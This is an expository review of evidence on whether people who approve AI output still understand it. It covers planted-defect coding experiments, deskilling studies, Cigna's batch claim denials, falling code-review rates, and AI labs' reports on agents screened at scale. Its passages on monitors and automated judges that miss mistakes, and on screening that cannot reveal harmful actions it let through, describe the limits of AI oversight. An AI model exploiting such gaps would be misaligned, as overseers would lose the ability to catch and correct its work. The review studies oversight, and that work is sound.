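For planning tasks, agreement is a poor test of whether a reviewer understands a recommendation. A competent controller can reject a safe plan, including one of their own, and can accept a plan they disagree with. Researchers learn more by asking reviewers what the plan gets wrong, such as a constraint it breaks or a risk it ignores, and they can check the answer if they planted the fault.

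### Code that passes its checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted faults of this kind in code. Like a schedule that satisfies every recorded constraint, code can pass all its automatic checks and still be wrong.

The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said they accepted plausible results without much thought and often noticed problems only when something broke. They then ran an experiment in which 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent that edited their file directly. Six participants rated themselves as beginner programmers, 23 as intermediate and seven as advanced.

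The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one task, visibly failed the automatic checks on another, and had a silent defect on the remaining one, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and reopen the requirements. The researchers had told them that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

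One task was to combine overlapping class times in the same room. The defective code also combined back-to-back classes, so classes from 9:00 to 10:00 and 10:00 to 11:00 became one two-hour class. The error was a single "less than or equal to" that should have been "less than". Only one of the 12 people who received this version fixed it. In another task, the code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Someone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a nonzero balance, and nine of 12 people fixed this error.

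Overall, participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

### Where the checking broke down

The researchers recorded participants' actions to trace how far each person got with each silent defect. In six of the 71 cases, participants relied on the required checks alone. In another 23, they added checks that were too general to be much use, such as running the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40, they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that exposed the defect.

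In five of those 35 cases, the participant did not realise that a result on the screen revealed the defect. In four more, the participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it. The other 26 ended with correct code. Participants fixed two further defects without a targeted test.

So most of the people who missed a defect had looked for one. This complicates the distinction between failing to find an error and failing to look, because someone who reruns the supplied example is checking the code, but with a test that could not reveal this error. Choosing a test that could reveal it takes some understanding of how the code might fail, which is part of what a reviewer would need to write the code.

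Participants did better in the second round.

| What participants did | Round 1 (36 defects) | Round 2 (35 defects) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Checked beyond the required tests | 33 | 32 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect that way | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect by any route | 10 | 18 |

Participants checked about as often in the second round as in the first, but they checked more relevant things and understood the results better. The improvement in fixing defects, from 28% to 51%, remained significant after adjusting for differences between tasks. Practice may explain some of the improvement. Participants also saw between rounds how their first three solutions had performed, and one said that an unexpected failure had made them suspect a trap. An employer could also tell reviewers what they had missed, but people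 at work usually have less reason to expect a trap in the next file.

### Confidence, time and recent failures

Participants' confidence barely predicted whether they had missed something. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they handed in code with a silent defect. Seeing their results after the first round did not make their confidence noticeably more accurate.

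Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked the code worked better. Sixteen of them fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a full point more thorough on the task they got right. The ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's work on different tasks, because people who generally gave high ratings did not check more than people who gave low ones.

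Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer time includes finding the fault, repairing it and testing the repair, so the difference does not show that five more minutes of checking would have caught the rest. Participants spent 62% of the time without typing when they succeeded and 43% when they did not, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish successes from failures.

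A visible failure may make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task whose code had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This would be worrying for anyone reviewing a system that is usually right, because they would mostly be working after a run of good results.

But the 11 cases came from six people. Participants fixed about 40% of silent defects whether or not they had a visible failure earlier in the round, so there is little sign that failures helped overall. Most of the contrast comes from the low figure after a correct task. Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

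Programming skill mattered more than experience with AI. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the beginner and advanced groups were small. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who seldom did. This suggests that supervising a coding agent depends largely on programming skill, and that frequent use of agents does not make up for a lack of it.

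The tasks were short, and one participant admitted to trying less hard because nothing important depended on the result. Nobody wrote the six functions without the agent, so some participants might have made the same mistakes in their own code.

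## Studies of unaided skill after using AI

The experiments so far test how people handle a machine's output on the day, so they cannot show whether months of using AI leave people less able to do the task alone, as Bainbridge predicted. To find that out, researchers have to test people without the AI after they have been using it.

Some studies test people's unaided skill before AI is introduced and again after months of use. This can be done in a real hospital, but anything else that changes in the meantime can affect the result. Other studies randomly choose who gets the AI, then remove it and test everyone. This isolates the AI's effect, but these experiments have usually lasted an hour or less.

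### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with better protection against bowel cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres, who averaged almost 28 years' experience and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres installed software that marks suspected growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI during about three months before installation and three months after.

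The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 colonoscopies) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The fall comes from a non-randomised comparison of two periods. The study is easy to mistake for a randomised trial because the centres were taking part in one, which assigned patients to colonoscopy with or without AI by date.

### What else changed in those months

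The later patients included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but they were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for being 60 or over, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later period. They did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so the earlier and later patients could still have differed in other ways.

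The number of diagnostic colonoscopies at the centres also rose, from 795 to 1,382, after Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed from the earlier ones, or the doctors may have hurried. The researchers could not check whether the doctors hurried because they had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera.

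The results with AI switched on also raise doubts about how much skill the doctors lost. In the later period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, compared with 28.4% without it in the earlier period. Yet in randomised trials, software of this kind raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points on average. The doctors may have become so much worse that the software could not make up for it. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, and in that case some of the fall in detection during colonoscopies without AI was not due to lost skill.

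Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors working without it in those trials had already grown used to it.

Part of the fall may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The rate at the centre that started highest fell by 12.1 percentage points, from 39.7%. The rate for the five women endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance.

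Even if AI caused the whole fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget something practised for decades, and they were still doing almost half their colonoscopies without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the software was off. If so, they were looking less carefully, which better habits might correct. The study did not measure attention, so it could not test this explanation. Sánchez classes the result as a signal that needs confirmation, and found no other direct evidence in a search that ended in August 2026.

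### A Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss

A contrary result had appeared that June. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (any growth on the bowel lining, including an adenoma) of 5 millimetres or more. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

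| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they were using it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse after using AI than before. Some individual doctors improved and others got worse.

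The trial's confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of roughly five points, so the trial does not rule out a loss somewhat smaller than the six points in Poland. The inexperienced doctors' last phase came about 17 months after their first, so ordinary learning could have hidden some harm. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that last phase.

The Polish doctors were also still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the software is gone. The Norwegian measure also excluded growths under 5 millimetres. If regular AI use mainly makes doctors less careful about tiny growths, the change would show up in the Polish study but not in the Norwegian one. The Polish figures are consistent with this, since the average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062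 before and 0.063 after).

Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline and the best detectors kept improving, though three years of practice could again have masked a loss. A letter about that study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found more large adenomas and more cancers in the colonoscopies done without AI. The letter suggests that the software may draw attention to trivial growths. If so, a doctor's detection rate could rise while the doctor found fewer important growths.

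### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than endoscopists. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and switched off the automatic systems. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer) off.

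Their physical flying was mostly sound, although Bainbridge had expected manual control to fade along with knowledge. On the way to the airport with both systems off, they left their assigned course once in 48 opportunities. They were worse at holding altitude, making five errors in 48 opportunities compared with one on autopilot.

The pilots did much worse at keeping track of the flight. Without the computer that normally handles navigation, 15 of the 16 could still tune a radio beacon and fly to it. After that, four forgot to set the final approach course, three descended below the minimum permitted altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after breaking off the landing. Only one pilot completed the whole sequence without a navigation error.

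The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings. The pilots almost always said that something was wrong, but they did not always work out what. When one heading indicator gave false readings, 15 pilots remarked on it and only nine diagnosed the fault. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 pilots found the cause, but 15 also let the aircraft approach a stall, and half of them triggered the stall warning at least four times. A reviewer of AI recommendations could similarly sense that an answer is odd without being able to say why.

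Casner and colleagues did not test these pilots before they began using automation, so the study cannot prove that they had once been better, though all 16 reported considerable training in the older navigation method. A 1971 experiment strengthens the case for real forgetting. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots kept most of their ability to control the aircraft, but they got worse at remembering procedures, calculating and recognising abnormal situations.

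Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues take this as a sign that following the automation closely helps preserve the skill. The study had 16 pilots and no random assignment, so the pattern could equally arise because some people concentrate better whatever the task.

People can also lose routine office skills. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When the system was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

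### Ten minutes of help, then none

Randomised experiments avoid the problem of other things changing at the same time. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people online for three such experiments, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. Two used fraction problems such as 5/6 − 1/3, and one used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admissions test. Half or slightly more of the participants could use GPT-5 while they worked. The researchers had given it the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

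The table shows the results on those three problems. Its last column gives the gap in correct answers in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual scores vary.

| Experiment | Correct, never had AI | Correct, after AI | Skipped, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fractions, first | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% | 0.45 |
| Fractions, second | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% | 0.20 |
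| Reading | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% | 0.42 |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could reach three by copying the AI's answers. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it. The second experiment fixed this problem by giving everyone a short test before the AI appeared. The gap shrank from 17 points to six, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

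Skipping shows a lack of persistence more directly than a wrong answer does, because participants knew they wouldn't be penalized for mistakes. In all three experiments, the gap in skipping was about half the gap in correct answers, so giving up more often could explain at most about half the harm. The rest came from wrong answers, which could reflect weaker skill or less effort.

How people used the AI seemed to affect how well they did later without it. In the second fractions experiment, the 61% who said they mainly asked for answers later got 65% right on their own, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints or clarification. The groups had scored about the same before they had the AI. But people chose how to use it, and those who asked for hints may have been more eager to learn.

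Much of the gap may be due to missed practice, so these results don't show that ten minutes of AI use destroys a skill. The people without AI had just practised on 11 or 12 fraction problems, seeing the correct solution whenever they made a mistake, while many of those with AI had been copying. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the gap lasted even an hour.

### Programmers learning a new library

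In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested a skill closer to reviewing. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half had access to an AI assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on finding errors, reading code and understanding the library's concepts.

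In two early trial runs, between a quarter and about a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, so Shen and Tamkin changed recruitment platforms and checked recordings of participants' screens.

According to Lenharo, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, a gap of about 0.74 standard deviations. This is well above the gaps Liu and colleagues found. The gap was largest for finding errors, the skill a person reviewing AI code needs most, and smallest for reading code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors while working and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how the library fails. The AI group was not significantly faster, although everyone in it finished both tasks and four of the 26 programmers without AI did not.

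Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings to see how people had used the assistant. Four who left all the coding to it scored 39%, and four who kept asking it to fix or check their code scored 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts, and corrected their own errors, scored 65%. Two who let the assistant write the code, then asked it questions until they understood that code, scored 86%. These groups are very small, and the participants chose their own approach. Still, the last two participants show that someone can have AI write code and still understand it.

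Participants used the assistant through a chat window, and some spent several minutes composing a single question. Shen and Tamkin expect more harm from coding agents, which require less thought from the user.

### Skills that never formed

None of the programmers in that experiment already knew Trio, so those who used AI learned less of a new skill rather than losing an old one. Experienced programmers were affected too. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, and those without AI scored higher at every level of experience.

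A before-and-after study can easily miss this kind of harm. A trainee who never learns to recognise a subtle adenoma shows no drop in score, and may even improve a little while learning much less than they could have. The trial compared the inexperienced Norwegian doctors only with their own earlier performance, so it cannot show how much they would have improved in the same time without AI. That would require a second group of trainees who never used it.

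Liu and colleagues cite two studies of students. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, secondary school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, though a version designed to guide students through the work reduced the harm. Barcaui found a lasting disadvantage among undergraduates who had used AI in their coursework.

Much of the evidence about people starting a career is still their own impressions. Most of the 13 junior software developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said that learning through AI was shallower than reading, researching and making mistakes. In 12 of the 13 accounts, juniors had stopped asking senior colleagues which library to use or how to write something, and asked mainly about the project's conventions, business rules and overall design. The AI may have given them good answers, but senior colleagues had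 fewer chances to notice what the juniors did not understand.

### Whether lost skill returns

None of these researchers tracked the same people through a loss of skill and a recovery. The Norwegian result could mean that skill dipped and recovered when the AI was removed, or that it never dipped. The Polish researchers did not retest their doctors after a period without AI.

Research on pilots gives some idea of how much practice different skills need. Mengelkoch and colleagues concluded that physical control, once well learned, needs only occasional practice, while the mental side of flying needs more frequent practice however well the pilot first learned it. American rules reflect this difference. They let private pilots fly in good visibility after almost two years without practice, but a pilot who flies by instruments can go only six months.

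Practice may also have to be varied. Pilots who said they rehearsed puzzling instrument readings in training handled the simulated failures no better than those who did not. Casner and colleagues suggest this is because airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, which does not prepare pilots for unfamiliar ones. There is less evidence about AI users. Mori told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now", so it is uncertain how well scheduled work without AI would protect a doctor's skills.

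### Scores without reasons

Most of these studies counted correct results. An endoscopist's detection rate does not show whether the doctor could explain why one growth looked dangerous and another harmless. The participants in the fraction experiments only had to enter the right number. The programming quiz and the simulated instrument failures came closer to testing reasoning, because people had to work out what had gone wrong.

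These studies also tested how well people do a task, which is only part of what an approver needs. An endoscopist whose unaided detection has declined might still be good at dismissing the software's false marks, and one whose detection has held up might have stopped questioning its marks. None of the researchers asked people who had spent months approving AI recommendations to reach and justify a conclusion on a new case without the AI's answer.

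## Records of how approvals are made in practice

Hospitals, insurers and software projects keep logs of the AI recommendations people approve in their ordinary jobs. These logs cover months of approvals, which experiments seldom do. Organizations keep them mostly for billing, security or management, so the logs contain little about what the reviewer understood.

### What a log contains

A typical log records who approved a recommendation, when it appeared and when the reviewer responded. The log may also record whether the reviewer changed the recommendation, what they wrote about it and whether anyone later corrected the result.

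Response times are informative mainly when they are very short. A doctor who approves a complicated treatment plan two seconds after opening it cannot have worked out the answer independently. A ten-minute response time is harder to interpret, because the doctor may have spent most of it on something else, such as a phone call.

Overrides are harder to interpret. Suppose a hospital's prescribing software warns that two drugs interact, and the doctor dismisses the warning after three seconds. The doctor may know that this patient has taken both drugs safely for years, or may dismiss every such warning. Another clinician could read the patient's notes and judge whether the dismissal was right, but the doctor may have acted out of habit even if it was. So an override rate alone is weak evidence of a doctor's skill.

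In planning, the outcome gives some indication of whether an override helped. Suppose an automated ordering system recommends 40 umbrellas for a shop and the manager orders 70. If the shop sells 65, the override helped. If it sells only 30, 40 are left in the stockroom. But if the manager accepts the order for 40 and the shop sells out, the sales record won't show how many more customers wanted one. A bad override can therefore be easier to spot than a bad approval. Even when an override helps, the record won't show whether the manager noticed a local festival missing from the forecast or just guessed well.

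Later corrections leave out any error that nobody noticed, so a team of careless reviewers may have a very clean record.

### Insurance denials at 1.2 seconds each

In one case, response times were too short for any real review. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX, a system that the American health insurer Cigna used to refuse payment for certain tests and treatments. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. PXDX compared each claim with a list of the procedures Cigna accepted for each diagnosis. Former employees said that doctors then signed off on rejecting the mismatched claims in batches, without seeing any patient records.

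Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, and another described submitting 50 in ten seconds. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

The doctors could probably have explained the computer's reasoning, since its only reason was that the procedure wasn't on the list for that diagnosis. But they had not opened the file that contained the evidence, and without it they could not have judged whether a particular patient needed the procedure, even with more time.

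Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of these denials for a $350 blood test that had confirmed the vitamin D deficiency his doctor suspected. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although documenting one would normally require a test. An independent reviewer then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

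Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said that it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that no patient lost care, because the reviews took place after treatment. Alan Muney, the former executive who developed the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, and that manual review would have meant hiring many more doctors. In his view, the list identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. If the list was sound, many of the denials may have been correct, but the doctors' signatures are not evidence that they were.

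Appeals provide only a partial check. Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial. In May 2023, ProPublica reported that the chair of a US House committee had asked Cigna for documents, and that several state and federal regulators were also looking into the practice. The chair noted that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans mainly for older people, appealed about one in five refusals to authorise a procedure in advance, and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded. This means that for every 100 refusals, about 80 were never appealed and Cigna or an outside reviewer reversed about 16. These figures do not give an error rate for PXDX, because the plans and the process were different and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

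Two Cigna members also sued in federal court in California. According to The Hospitalist, they argued that the company had broken a state rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim.

### Fewer comments on open-source code

Software projects keep a fuller record. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, a contributor proposes a change, and other people can comment on particular lines, request revisions or approve it. Someone then merges the change into the project.

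In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) studied records of merged changes at 224 organisations that develop AI, covering between 54,000 and 162,000 changes per quarter. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when they detected no changes written with AI, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. They identified AI use by traces such as the label that some coding tools add to a change, or an author account belonging to a coding agent.

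The table leaves out accounts that submit very large numbers of changes. A change counts as reviewed if at least one person other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Merged changes that a person reviewed | 77–78% | 79% | 71% |
| Comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Average lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
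| Average comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

People reviewed close to 80% of changes without detected AI use, about the same share as before, but their comments per thousand lines on those changes fell to 46% of the early-2024 rate. For AI-assisted changes, the comment rate was 36% of that same baseline, which was used because no AI-assisted changes were detected in early 2024.

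Bodkin and colleagues do not give the last two rows of the table, which are calculated from their monthly totals. These rows make the decline look smaller, because comments per reviewed change fell by only about a quarter and most of the drop in comments per line came from changes getting bigger. Still, a change with twice as many lines should usually give a reviewer more to ask about, so one comment on 772 lines probably means less scrutiny than one and a half comments on 366.

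The line counts also include program-generated files, which few reviewers would comment on. The researchers did not count remarks in a review's summary. A reviewer may have read every line and found nothing to say, or an AI reviewer may already have caught the small mistakes that people used to point out. Most changes received no line-by-line comments, with or without AI.

The group without detected AI use almost certainly includes some AI-written code. By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of changes carried a trace of AI, but some tools leave no trace and some ways of merging code erase it. Regular contributors with no detected AI use were submitting about 2.3 times as much code as in early 2024. Undetected AI use may explain part of that increase, and it could also help explain why comments fell in both groups.

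The eight-point gap in review rates may come from a few projects that merge a great many AI-assisted changes with little review, rather than from a general habit of doing so. The gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of active contributors instead of their number of changes.

The lowest review rates were for 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and only 20% in June 2026. Over roughly the same period, the accounts' share of all merged changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%. But in projects active throughout the study, people reviewed 44% of these accounts' changes in June 2026, which means that much of the fall came from projects that entered the data later. Bodkin and colleagues identified the accounts by volume alone and did not check whether they used AI.

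Comments per line fell by similar amounts in the projects active throughout, so newly added projects cannot explain that decline. Bodkin and colleagues call it "suggestive of reduced attention". They warn that neither falling nor stable numbers prove how well contributors understand their work, so they propose comprehension audits, in which contributors have to explain it. Leading AI companies may also review their private code differently from open-source projects.

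### What the AI companies report

Those companies have published figures on how much work AI does and how often people intervene. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging. In the second quarter of that year, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. But a reviewer trying to read all the code would still have eight times as much to read.

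An automated Claude reviewer now checks each proposed change for bugs before it can merge. Anthropic estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, all of which its engineers had missed. The tool may therefore reduce errors considerably without anyone understanding the code better. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

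In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report published by KSL, says the figure is for August and was 1% in March. AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. Bodkin and colleagues explain that "leads" means the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the results. They point out that the person can do this without understanding the work. For example, someone could approve a faster training program because it ran faster and passed its tests.

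Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the estimate alongside measures of computing power and of how well people can oversee AI agents. Bodkin and colleagues reviewed these measures and similar ones from OpenAI and found that none addressed what staff understood.

The closest record of how people approve AI work is how often they intervene. Anthropic reports that for a year its staff have been correcting, redirecting or taking over from Claude less and less often. This may be because Claude has improved, as its success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, another Claude model judges success by looking for sessions in which Claude clearly completed the task without needing correction, so a session counts as a success if both the engineer and the judge miss a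 mistake. Bodkin and colleagues add that the intervention rate cannot distinguish engineers who understand the code from those who keep asking for changes until the output looks right.

A lack of intervention can also be a sign of expertise. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. People usually decided what to do, while Claude decided how to do it. The more someone knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. A session with one instruction and no corrections might therefore come from an expert who asked for the right thing or from a novice who accepted whatever Claude produced.

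People may also be approving work outside their own fields. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 people, and found that staff were succeeding at tasks beyond their normal expertise. They are probably less able to work out the answers to such tasks themselves.

### Staff who no longer read the code

In *When AI builds itself*, one employee says it has been about five months since they last wrote any code. Another says that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

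Bodkin and colleagues quote similar remarks from two OpenAI researchers. Daniel Selsam wrote that he "barely" looks at raw code and that researchers are losing both the ability and the will to take real ownership of work done by models. The other, who posts as roon, wrote that staff now have to ask one copy of OpenAI's Astra model to read what another has produced, and that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

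These few people's remarks cannot show how common the practice is, but they are useful because an approval log would look the same whether or not the person had read the code. Selsam describes both people who can no longer check the work and people who no longer want to, two failures that investigators try to tell apart.

Outsiders can verify little of this. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR did not study what engineers understand, but an outside study of that might need much of the same confidential material.

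### When decisions come too fast to review

A code reviewer can usually spend an hour on a change, and a manager can usually think before changing an order, but their logs don't show whether they did. At Cigna, reviewers denied claims too quickly to have judged the patient's case independently.

Anthropic's agents act faster still. KSL reports that about 30,000 of them were working at any one time on the company's main internal platform in August 2026. The company screened each action before an agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. That is over 370 decisions per second, far too many for people to screen individually. A team could review a sample of the roughly 21,000 blocked actions, but would learn nothing from it about harmful actions that the screening had let through.

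Asking people to approve more of the steps could worsen the "approval fatigue" that Mitchell and colleagues warn about. They also note that the details a reviewer would need are scattered across parts of an agent system that can change or disappear. Even a reviewer with plenty of time may therefore be unable to reconstruct a decision later.

Anthropic seems to be moving further from step-by-step approval. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote in July 2026 that the company was at a stage where automatic checks review the work and people handle only exceptions. In the next stage he describes, Claude starts most of the agents itself.

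When individual decisions come this fast, people can still review the rules behind them. ProPublica reports that in 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to its PXDX list. In a presentation, the company estimated that this would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million. It also acknowledged that patients might pay more and would have a "negative customer experience". Cigna added the test. A doctor who spent a week examining the medical case for that one entry would have influenced more patients' claims than one who opened a few files each day.

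## Trading: supervisors' rules, inspections and failures

Trading firms, like Cigna with its list of procedures, have long had people decide in advance what the computer may do. The computer then applies those rules faster than anyone could follow. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Algorithmic Trading Briefing Note* (2015), by staff of financial supervisors from ten countries and the European Union, explains that traders can make an algorithm trade more or less aggressively within limits. The algorithm then generates the orders itself in response to the market, in thousandths or millionths of a second at the fastest firms.

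People approve models and limits in advance and handle exceptions during the day, such as an alert or a strategy that has hit a limit. To approve a model well, a reviewer has to foresee how it will behave in future markets, and there are no known correct answers to grade the reviewer against. Supervisors have mostly written rules about what staff should know and asked firms about their practices. These rules and responses are weaker evidence of reviewers' ability than the clinical experiments, because nobody planted a faulty algorithm and counted how many reviewers caught it.

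### What a reviewer can check in advance

*Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, a 2023 report by the Dutch financial markets regulator (AFM), gives an example that shows how much a reviewer's task can change even when the trading instructions barely change. In the example, an algorithm buys a share whenever it predicts that the price will be higher one second later. Experienced traders could write the prediction as a rule: if the price has risen more than 1% over the past ten seconds, expect it to keep rising. A reviewer can rederive this forecast from a price chart and challenge it, for instance by asking what happens if one large order caused the whole rise.

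The firm could instead train a logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates how likely an outcome is, on 1,000 market measurements. The instruction to buy if the forecast is "up" would stay the same. The reviewer could still read what the algorithm is allowed to do, but could no longer work out its forecast from a chart.

Reinforcement learning would also remove the first of these checks. In this method, software learns by trial and error which action best serves a goal such as profit. The firm gives the software a set of possible actions but doesn't know beforehand which one it will choose in a given market.

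When people cannot review the forecast, they depend more on the limits around it. The European Union's RTS 6 regulation, which took effect in January 2018, requires firms to block unusually large orders and orders priced outside a set range. Firms must also use throttles, which switch off a strategy after a set number of runs until a person examines it and turns it back on.

A faulty algorithm that buys €5,000 of shares 200 times a second and never sells would spend €1 million a second. RTS 6 requires monitoring systems to raise an alert within five seconds of detecting possible disorderly trading, so even if the system detects the fault at once, the firm may own €5 million of shares before anyone sees an alert. If someone then takes two minutes to understand the alert and stop the algorithm, the total reaches €125 million. A cap on the size of each order would not help, since every order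 is small, but a €10 million limit on the whole position would stop the buying after ten seconds.

The person who chose that limit, perhaps months earlier, can do more to contain the loss than the person who answers the alert. But choosing it takes knowledge of the strategy, because a limit that is too low will interrupt ordinary trading and lead traders to ask for a higher one, while one that is too high won't contain the loss when it happens.

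Restarting a strategy after a throttle has stopped it is closer to approving a single recommendation. Someone has to decide whether a burst of orders came from a fault or from a sound strategy in a busy market, and the firm may be losing business while they decide.

### Effective challenge at American banks

The US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, made "effective challenge" a guiding principle in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The guidance said that this critical, independent review depends on incentives, competence and influence.

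A reviewer can fail for lack of any one of these, and training helps only with competence.

The 2011 guidance warned that people who use a model are less likely to challenge a result that works to their advantage. Suppose a model values a trader's bonds at 102 when buyers would pay only 99. Even a trader with the skill to spot the error has little reason to report it, because it inflates their reported profit. If the model valued the bonds at 96, the same trader would probably ask for an explanation.

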